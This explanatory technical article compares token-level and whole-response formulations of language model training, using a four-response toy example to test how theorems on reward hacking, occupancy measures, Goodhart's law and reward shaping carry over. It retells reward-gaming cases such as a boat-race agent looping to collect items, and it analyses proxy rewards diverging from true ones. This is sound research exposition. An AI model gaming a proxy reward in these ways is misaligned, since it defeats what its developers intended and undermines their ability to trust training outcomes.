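# Language generation as a token-level MDP or a contextual bandit: what happens to theorems about reward hacking

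## Two ways to describe how a language model writes

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its behaviour and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models use it late in training, when a model can already write fluent text, to make its answers more helpful or more often correct. The score is usually a stand-in for what the developers want. When training raises the score but worsens what they wanted, researchers call this *reward hacking*, and they have developed theory about when it can happen and what limits the damage. Much of that theory covers step-by-step decision-making in general, including robot control and game playing. Language generation is an unusual special case, which researchers describe either as a long series of small decisions or as one large decision.

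### States, actions and returns

The general framework is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has states, actions, a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action, and a reward function that assigns a number to each state and action. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates these parts with a thermostat. The state is the room temperature, and the actions are heater on and heater off. The physics of the room determines the transition rule. The reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of a 70°F target, and 0 otherwise. A *policy* assigns a probability to each action in each state. For example, "heater on below 70°F, otherwise off" is a policy whose probabilities are all 0 or 1.

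One run of the process is an *episode*, and the sum of its rewards is its *return*. Many treatments multiply a reward that arrives k steps later by γᵏ, where the *discount factor* γ lies between 0 and 1. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that a process that never ends needs γ below 1 to keep the return finite. If the process stops, γ can equal 1. Both the transitions and the policy can be random, so the usual measure of a policy is its *expected* return, the average over all the episodes it might produce.

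### One token at a time

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary (about 128,000 of them for Meta's Llama 3). At each step the model computes a probability for every token, and the software draws one and appends it to the text. The *token-level MDP* treats each step as an action. The state is the *prefix*, which is the prompt plus the response so far. The policy is the language model.

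Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, write this out in full. The next state is the old prefix with the new token appended. When the model produces an end-of-sequence token, the process enters a final state where nothing changes and there is no further reward. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Hista and Numca*, add the other usual way of stopping, a maximum length. Appending a token involves no chance, so all the randomness comes from the policy. In the thermostat example, the next state also depends on chance, because a draught may cool the room whatever the heater does.

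The framework allows a reward at every token, and *DPO Meets PPO* (2024) uses one. More often the reward is zero until the last token, which receives the score for the whole response. Nearly everyone then sets γ to 1. If a response of T tokens receives a score R, its discounted return is γᵀ⁻¹R, so a γ below 1 would make the same positive score worth less for a longer answer. Lambert sees no principled justification for such a discount when the score applies to the whole response. Practice was less settled a few years ago. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) used 0.95 as its standard setting and reported that, on a task built from IMDB film reviews, a discount of 1 made the text less natural while sentiment scores stayed about the same.

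### The whole response at once

A *contextual bandit* is a decision problem with a single step, in which the learner sees a context, picks one action and receives a reward. For a language model, the context is the prompt and the action is the entire response. Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *CPGD*, call this a response-level MDP, with the prompt as its only state. According to Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, its main appeal is that there is no environment to explore, since appending tokens is deterministic, so simpler training methods become available.

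| | Token-level MDP | Contextual bandit |
|---|---|---|
| State | Prompt plus the tokens written so far | Prompt |
| Action | Next token | Whole response |
| What follows an action | The prefix grows by one token | The episode ends |
| Policy | A probability for each next token, at each prefix | A probability for each response |
| Usual reward | Zero until the last token, then the score | The score |
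| Steps per episode | As many as the response has tokens | One |

The price is the number of actions. With 128,000 tokens to choose from, there are about 10⁵¹ different responses of exactly ten tokens.

### Four possible responses

The comparison is easy to check with a much smaller model. Suppose there is one prompt, the vocabulary has two tokens, *a* and *b*, and every response is exactly two tokens long. The fixed length makes a stop token unnecessary. *A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (2026) makes the same simplification for responses of any fixed length. The possible responses are aa, ab, ba and bb.

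As a token-level MDP, this is a small tree with the prompt at its root. The root branches to the prefixes a and b, then a branches to aa and ab, and b branches to ba and bb. The tree ends at these four strings. The model chooses between two options at each of three places (the root, a and b). As a contextual bandit, the same model chooses only at the prompt, from all four complete strings.

Say the model begins with *a* with probability 0.6 and with *b* with probability 0.4. After a first *a*, it writes *a* or *b* with probability 0.5 each. After a first *b*, it writes *a* with probability 0.25 and *b* with probability 0.75. Multiplying along the branches gives the probability of each response:

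- aa: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3
- ab: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3
- ba: 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1
- bb: 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3

The general rule, for a prompt x and a response y of T tokens, is

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁).

We can also calculate the token probabilities from the probabilities of whole responses. The responses that begin with *b* have total probability 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, so the model writes *b* first with probability 0.4 and then writes *a* with probability 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 0.25. The division fails only at a prefix that the model never reaches, where the token probabilities don't affect what it writes. Both descriptions can therefore express every possible way of answering.

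The two descriptions also give the same expected return. Suppose a scorer gives 1 to *aa*, 2 to *bb* and 0 to the other two responses. In the bandit, the expected score is 0.3 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.9. In the tree, the expected score is 0.5 after a first *a* and 1.5 after a first *b*, so at the root it is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1.5 = 0.9. Han and Hu state the general result that the expected score of a response equals the expected undiscounted return of the token-level MDP that gives the score as the reward at the last token.

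Only one sequence of actions leads to each prefix in the tree, a property that most MDPs lack. The prefix ba, for example, can only come from choosing *b* and then *a*, because the prefix is itself the record of those actions. Such a process is called *tree-structured*, and *Correlated Proxies* (2024), a paper on reward hacking, relies on this property of language generation. The thermostat's process is not tree-structured, because a room can reach 65°F by warming up or by cooling down, and can return there all day. A well-known case of reward hacking, which Yang and colleagues retell, depends on such returns. In a boat-racing game that rewarded collecting items, the trained agent circled in one small area, repeatedly picking up the same items, and never finished the race. A language model can repeat a phrase, but each repetition makes the prefix longer, so the model never returns to an earlier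 state.

### Scored whole, trained in pieces

In practice developers mix the two descriptions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare two responses to the same prompt, and developers use the comparisons to fit a *reward model*, a network that takes a prompt and a complete response and returns one number, r(x, y). The standard fit assumes that annotators prefer y to y′ with probability

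exp r(x, y) ÷ (exp r(x, y) + exp r(x, y′)).

This formula contains no individual tokens, so up to this point the problem is a bandit. The next stage is often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm for multi-step processes. PPO trains a second network, the *critic*, to estimate the expected return from each prefix onwards, and adjusts the probability of each token according to its *advantage*, which is how much that token raised or lowered the expected return.

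Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, call this "an interesting contradiction" because the reward is defined for a bandit, while the value function and the optimisation work per token. They contrast it with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model and was originally derived entirely within the bandit. The mixture goes back at least to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT. That paper describes its set-up as a bandit environment with one prompt, one response and one reward, but adds a penalty at every token for drifting from the *reference model*, the model with which fine-tuning began. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same method, with the reward model's score given at the end and the penalty spread over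 the tokens.

The four-response model shows how the two kinds of update differ. Without the penalty, the response *ba* scores 0, against an average of 0.9. A bandit-style method computes one advantage for the whole response, 0 − 0.9 = −0.9, and applies it to both tokens, so both become less likely. A token-level method with a perfect critic computes an advantage for each token. The first token, *b*, raised the expected score from 0.9 to 1.5, so its advantage is +0.6. The second, *a*, lowered it from 1.5 to 0, so its advantage is −1.5. The two advantages still add up to −0.9, but the token-level method makes an opening *b* more likely, while the bandit-style method makes it less likely.

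Over many samples from the current model, this discrepancy averages out, and both methods follow the same gradient. It averages out less fully when the samples come from a slightly older version of the model, as they usually do. Training must then reweight each sample by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. For a whole response, that ratio is a product over all its tokens, and Han and Hu warn that small discrepancies compound. A ratio of 1.01 per token becomes about 21,000 over a thousand tokens. Separate ratios for each token stay much closer to 1, but they correspond to a different objective. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) treats that objective as a first-order approximation to the response-level one, accurate when the old and new models are close. So two descriptions with identical expected returns can still lead to different training algorithms.

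### Both descriptions in current use

Researchers still use both descriptions. Liu and colleagues call both "widely considered", prove that their method converges in the response-level version, and then implement the loss per token. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) explicitly switches between the two in its pseudocode. *A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) and *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) start from the token-level MDP, while *Demystifying Design Choices of Reinforcement Fine-tuning* (2026) treats each query as a context and each sampled answer as one pull of an arm. *SeeUPO* (2026) sorts the mainstream methods into token-level and sequence-level families and notes that the sequence-level family reduces to a contextual bandit when a task has a single turn.

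Some of these choices reflect a real disagreement about PPO's critic. In *SPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) think the token-level description causes PPO's trouble on long mathematical problems. In their tests on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, ordinary PPO averaged 44.1 over five mathematics benchmarks, slightly below the model's 45.0 before training, while their bandit-style variant reached 48.1. Chen and colleagues also find the critic inaccurate. They compared its estimates with the results of sampling many continuations from the same prefix. On problems new to the critic, its average error was 0.161, barely below the 0.164 from assigning every prefix the average score of the responses to that prompt. But they conclude that training needs better estimates for prefixes, and they keep the token-level description. Wang and colleagues' method assigns credit as in a bandit, but it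 still limits its updates token by token.

### What carries over from general theory

The *true reward* expresses what the designer wants, and the *proxy reward* is the imperfect one that training optimises. In the four-response model, let the true reward be 1 for aa and 0 for everything else, and let the proxy be the scorer above, which correctly gives aa 1 but gives bb 2 instead of 0. The current model has an expected proxy reward of 0.9 and an expected true reward of 0.3. The policy that does best on the proxy always writes bb, earning a proxy reward of 2 and a true reward of 0. These figures are the same in the tree and in the bandit.

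The choice of description can matter to the theory even though both descriptions are MDPs (the bandit is one with a single step). A theorem that holds for every MDP holds for both, but it may hold trivially if the difficulty it addresses cannot arise in a tree or in a single step. Impossibility results may not carry over at all. A proof that *some* MDP has a bad property often constructs one, and the construction may need features that text generation from a single prompt lacks, such as a loop or randomness in the environment.

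Technical assumptions can also prevent a theorem from applying directly. Rafailov and colleagues wanted to use a one-to-one correspondence between reward functions and the optimal values of actions. Earlier work had established it for γ below 1, but they had to prove it again for the undiscounted token-level MDP. Many results about reward hacking concern the *occupancy measure*, which records how often a policy takes each action in each state. In the small example, it consists of six numbers in the token-level MDP, one for each branch of the tree, and four in the bandit, one for each response. A theorem about the occupancy measure may keep its full content when applied to a language model, lose part of it, or become a different statement, and the outcome may differ between the two descriptions.

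## Occupancy measures when every state is a prefix

The six numbers for the token-level MDP and the four for the bandit are two versions of the same object. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, define the occupancy measure of a policy as

η(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s, aₜ = a).

A policy's occupancy measure adds up, for each state s and action a, the probability of being in s and taking a at step t, over all steps, with later steps discounted. When the discount factor γ is 1, it is the expected number of times the policy takes a in s.

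If each such visit earns a reward R(s, a), the expected return is

J = Σ η(s, a) × R(s, a),

summed over all states and actions. For the current model and the proxy of the four-response example, only the branches to aa and bb carry a reward, and the sum is 0.9, as before.

The return is linear in the occupancy measure η. For any reward, a policy whose occupancy measure lies halfway between those of two others therefore has a return halfway between theirs. Questions about rewards can then be treated geometrically, with the achievable occupancy measures as points and each reward as a direction in which the return increases.

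### The achievable set in a general MDP

Many lists of non-negative numbers are not the occupancy measure of any policy, because a policy can leave a state only as often as it arrives there. For every state s′, the entries must satisfy

Σₐ η(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) η(s, a),

where μ(s′) is the probability of starting in s′ and the last sum runs over all states s and actions a. Karwowski and colleagues show that the solutions form a polytope, the equivalent of a polygon in any number of dimensions, whose corners all come from deterministic policies.

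The transition probabilities appear in these equations, so the polytope depends on the environment. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, use an environment with one state and two actions, one that returns to the same state and one that ends the episode. There the condition reduces to η(end) + (1 − γ) η(loop) = 1. With γ = 0.9, the achievable points form a line segment from zero loops and one ending to ten discounted loops and no ending. With γ = 0.5, the maximum is two discounted loops. Without discounting, the number of loops has no upper bound, because a policy can loop forever.

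We can usually recover the policy from its occupancy measure by dividing η(s, a) by its sum over all actions in state s. For processes with a fixed number of steps, *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (2024) uses a separate occupancy measure for each step, since a policy might act differently in the same state at steps 3 and 7. Text generation doesn't need a step index because the length of a prefix gives the step.

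### Why prefixes give a simplex

A response passes through any given prefix once or not at all. The expected number of visits to a prefix is therefore the probability that the response begins with it, and η(s, a) is the probability that the response begins with s followed by the token a. In the example, the general conditions shrink to three:

- The entries for a first *a* and a first *b* add up to 1.
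- The entries for aa and ab add up to the entry for a first *a*.
- The entries for ba and bb add up to the entry for a first *b*.

| Policy | First *a* | First *b* | aa | ab | ba | bb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always aa | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always ab | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always ba | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Always bb | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Current model | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

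The last row is the average of the other four, weighted by the probabilities of the four responses (0.3, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.3). The same holds for every policy, with its own response probabilities as the weights. Adding up the probabilities of all the responses that begin with each prefix turns a distribution over responses into an occupancy measure. Reading off the entries for the last tokens recovers the distribution. Both operations are linear, and they are inverses of each other.

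The proof also needs every distribution over responses to come from some policy. We can construct that policy with the division used earlier to recover token probabilities. When we multiply the ratios along a response, each numerator cancels the next denominator, leaving the probability of the response. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) states that this holds for language models in general. If next-token probabilities come from a distribution over strings, their product along a string equals the probability of that string under the distribution.

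For a single prompt, the achievable occupancy measures in the token-level MDP form a copy of the *simplex*, the set of all probability distributions over responses. A simplex is a triangle for three responses and a tetrahedron for four. In the bandit, the occupancy measure is the distribution over responses, so the achievable set is the same simplex without the MDP's extra coordinates.

The simplex has fewer corners than the tree has deterministic policies. A deterministic policy picks one token at each of the three prefixes, so there are eight such policies. But the choice after *b* doesn't affect the occupancy measure of a policy that always starts with *a*, and likewise for the choice after *a* when a policy always starts with *b*. Two policies therefore correspond to each of the four corners. With three tokens per response, there would be 128 deterministic policies and eight corners.

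If response length has no limit, a model may never finish a response, and the probabilities of its finite outputs can then add up to less than 1. Du and colleagues describe a model that writes another *a* with probability 0.7, stops with probability 0.1, and otherwise writes *b* forever. Its finite outputs have a total probability of only 1/3. Du and colleagues also prove that Transformers, the networks behind current language models, always finish with probability 1. A maximum length removes the problem for any model and keeps the tree finite.

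### Counting dimensions

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for a general MDP, the set of achievable occupancy measures has |S|(|A| − 1) dimensions, where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. Each state contributes |A| − 1 dimensions because its action probabilities must add up to 1. The proof assumes endless, discounted episodes, so it doesn't directly cover a tree that ends after two tokens.

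A direct count gives the same formula. A tree that consists only of the prompt has one endpoint. Giving an endpoint m possible next tokens replaces it with m new endpoints, a gain of m − 1. When the tree is complete, the sum of m − 1 over all prefixes equals the number of responses minus 1, which is the dimension of the simplex. This holds even if the responses differ in length.

The example has three prefixes with two possible next tokens each, so 3 × (2 − 1) = 3 = 4 − 1. In general, with k tokens and responses of length H, there are 1 + k + … + kᴴ⁻¹ prefixes, and multiplying by k − 1 gives kᴴ − 1. The bandit has one state and kᴴ actions, which also gives kᴴ − 1.

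The count is correct only if finished responses have no actions. If we counted aa, ab, ba and bb as four more states with two idle actions each, the formula would give 7 × 1 = 7 dimensions, four of which would describe choices made after the text is complete.

With several prompts, the policy controls the responses but not how often each prompt arrives. The achievable set is then a product of simplices, one for each prompt, each scaled by that prompt's frequency. Suppose one prompt makes up three quarters of the traffic and another the rest, and each has the same four possible responses. The set has 3 + 3 = 6 dimensions and 4 × 4 = 16 corners. A single simplex over all eight prompt-response pairs would have seven dimensions, but it would include points where the policy has changed the mix of prompts. The bandit has the same restriction, so in both descriptions the simplex result applies to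 each prompt separately.

### Mixing two policies

Suppose a developer flips a fair coin before each response to decide which of two models writes it. The distribution over responses is then the average of the two models' distributions. Since any distribution over responses can be produced by some policy, a single model could produce this same distribution without the coin.

For example, let one model write *a* at every step and the other write *b* at every step. The coin gives aa half the time and bb half the time. A single model can match this by choosing its first token at random and then repeating it. Averaging the two models' token probabilities instead gives *a* and *b* equal chances at every step, so each of the four responses has probability 0.25. The coin flip earns 1.5 on the proxy, while the averaged model earns 0.75.

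When both models can reach a prefix, the single model has to weight their next-token probabilities by how likely each was to reach it. An equal mixture of the current model and one that always writes aa starts with *a* with probability 0.8 and writes aa with probability 0.65, so after a first *a* it writes another *a* with probability 0.65 ÷ 0.8 ≈ 0.81. A plain average of the two models' probabilities at that prefix would be 0.75.

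In a general MDP, the state may not show which policy the coin flip selected. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a hallway in which an agent can move left or right. Mixing "always go left" with "always go right" means choosing a direction once per episode and keeping to it, whereas mixing their action probabilities means choosing again at every step. If every episode begins in the same cell, a policy that looks only at the current cell can reproduce the first kind of mixture, because the agent's position shows which way it has been going. If episodes begin in different cells, no such policy can, because an agent that has just arrived in a cell from the right must keep going left, while an agent that starts in that cell must go either way with equal probability. The mixture is then not a *stationary* policy, one whose action probabilities depend only on the current state.

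Game theorists draw this distinction with the term *perfect recall*, meaning that a player remembers everything they have seen and done. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) states Kuhn's 1953 theorem that, with perfect recall, any random choice among complete plans has an equivalent strategy that randomises step by step. The textbook also gives a one-player counterexample without perfect recall. In the terms used here, a model that chooses its second token without seeing its first cannot write *aa* and *bb* half the time each. To avoid *ab*, it must either never start with *a*, which rules out *aa*, or never write *b* second, which rules out *bb*. A language model that sees its whole prefix has perfect recall. Its token-level occupancy measure is what game theorists call the *sequence form* of a strategy, which, according to *Efficient representations for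 team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026), Romanovskii discovered and von Stengel later rediscovered.

General MDPs keep a weaker property. Laroche and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, for any policy, including a mixture, there is a stationary policy with the same occupancy measure. The stationary policy therefore has the same expected return under every reward, but it may behave differently. In their looping environment, take a policy that always loops three times and then stops. A stationary policy that loops with probability 3/4 also averages three loops and one stop, but its episodes vary in length, and only about 11% of them have exactly three loops. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) note in *STARC* that in a general MDP there may be no policy that produces a given distribution over trajectories. For a single prompt in the token tree, such a policy always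 exists. This matters for proofs about hackability because the easiest ones mix policies.

### The geometry of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Karwowski and colleagues study one version of it, in which training on a proxy first raises the true reward and then lowers it. They explain the pattern with the geometry of the polytope. Inside the polytope, the fastest way to raise the proxy is to move along the proxy's direction. If the angle between the two rewards' directions is below 90°, the true reward rises as well. Eventually the path hits a boundary and has to bend, and the new direction may lower the true reward. A smaller angle between the rewards makes this less likely.

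The angle between two rewards must not depend on any part of either reward that cannot affect a comparison between policies. Adding 5 to every response's score, for instance, changes the reward vector but not the ranking of policies. Karwowski and colleagues define the angle by projecting both rewards onto the span of the polytope. Taken literally, this definition would keep the constant in the bandit case, because the bandit's simplex spans the whole space. Their theorem that the angle is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies alike requires projecting onto the directions in which occupancy measures can change, and the calculations below use this projection.

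Compare a reward that pays 1 only for aa with one that pays 1 only for ab. Every possible change in the distribution over responses is a combination of three perpendicular changes:

1. Move one unit of probability from ab to aa.
2. Move one unit from bb to ba.
3. Move one unit from the responses that start with *b* to those that start with *a*, split evenly within each pair.

The first two have squared length 2 in both descriptions. The third changes each response's probability by ½, so its squared length in the bandit is 4 × ¼ = 1. In token coordinates it also changes the two first-token entries by 1 each, so its squared length is 3.

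The first change raises the return by 1 under the reward for aa and lowers it by 1 under the reward for ab. The second affects neither return, and the third raises both by ½. To get the inner product of the projected rewards, we multiply each change's two effects, divide by the change's squared length, and sum the results. In the bandit, the inner product is −1/2 + 1/4 = −1/4. Each projected reward has squared length 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, so the cosine of the angle between them is −1/3. In token coordinates, the inner product is −1/2 + 1/12 = −5/12, each squared length is 1/2 + 1/12 = 7/12, and the cosine is −5/7.

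| Rewards compared | Cosine in the bandit | Cosine in token coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for aa only, 1 for ab only | −1/3 (109°) | −5/7 (136°) |
| 1 for aa only, 1 for ba only | −1/3 (109°) | −1/7 (98°) |
| The true reward and the proxy of the example | 0.17 (80°) | 0.34 (70°) |

Any two different responses are equally far apart in the bandit, but in the tree aa is closer to ab, which shares its first token, than to ba. Discounting changes the angles again, and with γ = 0.5 in the token coordinates the first cosine becomes −17/19. These differences don't affect how a reward ranks policies, because each policy's expected return is the same in both descriptions. Any theorem stated only in terms of rankings therefore carries over between them, while the numbers in a theorem about angles change.

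The difference affects the predicted course of training. Training might start with all four responses equally likely, so that the true reward (1 for aa) is 0.25, and follow the steepest path for the proxy (1 for aa, 2 for bb). In the bandit, ab and ba reach zero probability at the same moment, when aa has probability 1/3. After that, bb can grow only if aa shrinks, so the true reward falls from its peak of 1/3 to 0. In token coordinates, ba reaches zero first, when aa has probability 4/11 (about 0.36). The path then bends, but aa keeps growing until ab also reaches zero, so the true reward peaks at 0.4 before falling to 0. Both paths show Goodhart's law and end at the same policy. Karwowski and colleagues expect most training algorithms to follow the steepest path roughly. A real language model would not follow either path exactly, because training adjusts the network's parameters rather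 than the probabilities directly.

Their proposed remedy also depends on the angle. If the designer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, training should stop once the gain in proxy return per unit of distance moved in the polytope falls below sin θ times the length of the projected proxy. They prove that the true reward never falls under this rule if training follows the steepest path. With θ set to the exact angle in each description, the rule stops both paths of the example at their first bend, where the true reward is 1/3 in the bandit and 4/11 in token coordinates. In token coordinates this is too early, since the true reward would still have risen to 0.4. A designer who assumed an angle of at most 75° would be right in token coordinates and wrong in the bandit, so a bound on the angle is of little use unless we know which coordinates it refers to.

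Karwowski and colleagues tested these ideas on small artificial environments. In about 19% of 30,400 cases, the true reward rose and then fell. Early stopping prevented the fall every time, but it lost an average of 10% to 44% of the true reward, depending on the environment. One of the environments was a tree, but half of its endpoints led back to the root, so an agent could revisit states, whereas a language model cannot revisit a prefix. The experiments therefore support the general account without testing it on text generation. The researchers also had to approximate the steepest path, because the exact projection took too much computation. This problem is much worse for language models, since the number of prefixes grows exponentially with the length of the response.

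*STARC* proves that any two measures of distance between rewards agree up to constant factors if both bound worst-case regret from above and below. The projected angle is equivalent to a measure of this kind. The choice of coordinates still matters, because the constants depend on the environment and can be enormous in the token tree. If probability moves between opening tokens and the change is spread evenly over everything that follows, the squared length of the change is larger in token coordinates than in the bandit by a factor equal to the number of prefixes. That factor is 3 in the example and about 10⁴⁶ for ten-token responses from a vocabulary of 128,000.

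## Token rewards, whole-response rewards and shaping

Unlike the angle between two rewards, the order in which a reward ranks policies does not depend on the coordinates. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse and colleagues call two rewards *equivalent* on a set of policies if both rank those policies in the same order. They call a reward *trivial* if every policy in the set has the same expected return. Two rewards form a hackable pair if they rank some two policies in strictly opposite order, so equivalent rewards are never a hackable pair.

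### Six token rewards, four totals

Suppose a designer rewards individual tokens in the four-response model. An opening *a* earns 1 and an opening *b* earns 0. After an opening *a*, another *a* earns 0 and *b* earns 2. After an opening *b*, either token earns 1. The totals are 1 for aa, 3 for ab, 1 for ba and 1 for bb. Without discounting, the token rewards affect the ranking of policies only through these totals.

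Every token reward therefore has an equivalent bandit reward. Assigning the whole score to the last token also turns any bandit reward into a token reward, as Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2025) do in *ShiQ*.

Six token rewards contain two more numbers than four totals. The extra two describe how much reward to move between the first and second tokens, separately for responses that begin with *a* and with *b*. The standard way to move reward like this is *potential-based shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, introduced. The designer chooses a *potential* Φ(s) for each state and adds

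γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for moving from s to s′. Let γ be 1, and let the potential be 5 at the prefix a, −2 at the prefix b, and 0 at the prompt and at finished responses.

| Response | Original token rewards | Shaped token rewards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 1, 0 | 6, −5 | 1 |
| ab | 1, 2 | 6, −3 | 3 |
| ba | 0, 1 | −2, 3 | 1 |
| bb | 0, 1 | −2, 3 | 1 |

In a tree, two token-level reward functions that give every response the same total differ only by shaping. The potential of each prefix is the sum of the differences between their rewards along the path to it. This is well defined because only one path leads to each prefix, and it is zero at the prompt and at finished responses, where the totals agree. The count also works in larger trees. Each token leads to its own finished response or unfinished prefix, so there are as many token rewards as there are responses and unfinished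 prefixes, excluding the prompt.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) describes another way to change the reward in a general MDP, which it calls S′-redistribution. If an action can lead to several next states, a designer can move reward from one of them to another while keeping the action's expected reward the same. In text generation, a token leads to only one next prefix, so S′-redistribution has no effect.

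Different totals can also give the same ranking of policies. For a single prompt, two sets of totals do so exactly when one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. With several prompts, the constant can vary by prompt, but the multiplier must be the same for all of them. Doubling the totals for only one prompt makes good answers to it count for more, which can reverse the ranking of two policies that do well on different prompts.

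Adding a constant for each prompt is equivalent to using a non-zero potential at the start. *HarnessMDP* (2026) proves that such a potential lowers every policy's expected return by the same amount, the potential's average over the starting states. Human comparisons can't be used to determine this constant either, because adding 10 to the scores of both responses to a prompt doesn't change the probabilities given by the preference formula used to fit reward models. According to the 2022 *Invariance* paper, such ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data gives the same result in its intended use. The constant is therefore harmless when ranking policies, but not when comparing scores between prompts, for instance to find the questions that a model answers worst.

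### What shaping can and cannot change

Ng and colleagues wanted to give learners more frequent feedback without changing the task. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of slides on their paper, shows how a badly chosen bonus can change the best behaviour. A cyclist gets a reward of −1 for every move and 100 at the goal. If the designer adds 3 for each move towards the goal, going forward and back gives 2 − 1 = 1, and the cyclist does best by repeating this forever. If the bonus instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, moving back also subtracts 3, so the same loop gives 2 − 4 = −2. Klassen also cites a 1998 experiment in which a simulated cyclist with a similar bonus rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius.

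A language model can't return to a prefix to collect its bonus again, but a single bonus can change the ranking of responses. In the example, an extra 3 for an opening *b* would raise the totals of ba and bb to 4, above ab's 3. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) similarly notes that one-time milestone bonuses prevent repeated collection but can still change which trajectories a reward favours.

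Ng and colleagues also prove a converse: any change to the reward other than shaping and positive scaling can make some policy look optimal when it isn't, unless we assume more about the MDP. If we consider only one particular tree, other changes can be safe too. For example, raising ab's score from 3 to 4 leaves it the best response, although no shaping produces this change. But even in that tree, only shaping and positive scaling preserve the whole ranking of policies.

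*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) states that shaping must also use the same discount as the return, and that the potential must be zero at the end. If we shaped the example with γ = 0.9 but added up the rewards without discounting, the totals would become 0.5, 2.5, 1.2 and 1.2, and the responses aa and ba would no longer tie.

A well-chosen potential makes learning much easier. Klassen points out that the ideal potential is the best return still available from each state. In the example, this is 3 at the prompt, 2 after *a* and 1 after *b*. The shaped reward is then −2 for an opening *b*, −2 for an *a* after *a*, and 0 for the other four tokens. It penalizes each token by the return lost compared with the best choice, so a learner that looks only one token ahead finds *ab*.

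The designer rarely knows this potential and may have to learn it. *Length Value Model* (2026) proposes a potential based on a network's estimate of how much of the response remains. The estimate depends on the current policy, and the paper warns that the usual guarantee doesn't apply directly if the potential changes with the policy during training.

### Preferences that a reward can express

A *Markov* reward depends only on the current state and action. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) ask which tasks a designer can specify with one. They consider three kinds of task: a set of acceptable policies, an ordering of policies, and an ordering of trajectories. For each kind, they show that in some environment there is a task no Markov reward can express.

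The same example works for all three. An agent passes through two states in turn, has the same two actions, *a* and *b*, in each, and should use each action once. The sequences *ab* and *ba* should therefore earn more reward than *aa* and *bb*. But the second state is the same whatever the agent did in the first, so there are only four rewards to set: *a* first, *b* first, *a* second and *b* second. The combined reward for *ab* and *ba* is the sum of all four, and so is the combined reward for *aa* and *bb*, so the two good sequences can't both earn more than the two bad ones.

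In the token tree, the second token's reward can depend on the first token, so a reward of 1 at the end of ab and ba, and 0 otherwise, expresses the task. Rewards can express any other ordering of responses too, because we can number the responses from worst to best and give each number as the reward at the last token. The impossibility result for trajectories therefore does not apply here.

Some orderings of policies are still impossible in the tree. No reward can rank one of the tree's two policies that always produce aa above the other, and Abel and colleagues give a similar example with a state that the agent never reaches. The bandit has only one deterministic policy per response, so for a single prompt a reward can put its deterministic policies in any order.

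With a second prompt, the original problem returns in both descriptions. Suppose two equally common prompts paraphrase the same yes-or-no question, and the designer only wants the model to answer both the same way. The reward function receives one prompt and one answer at a time. The two consistent policies, "yes to both" and "no to both", therefore have the same combined expected reward as the two inconsistent policies, so they can't both do better than the inconsistent ones. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives an equivalent example with a random starting state and shows that some richer kinds of objective can express the ordering.

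Preferences about randomised policies face a more basic limit, since the return of a mixture always lies between the returns of its parts. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that when a designer combines several rewards to rank policies, a single reward can reproduce the ranking only if the combination is equivalent to a weighted sum. Suppose one reward gives 1 for aa, another gives 1 for bb, and the designer ranks policies by the lower of their two expected returns. "Always aa" and "always bb" both get 0, while an equal mixture gets 0.5. No single reward can rank the mixture above both. A designer could score each response by the lower of its two rewards, but that is a different objective, and here it would give every response 0.

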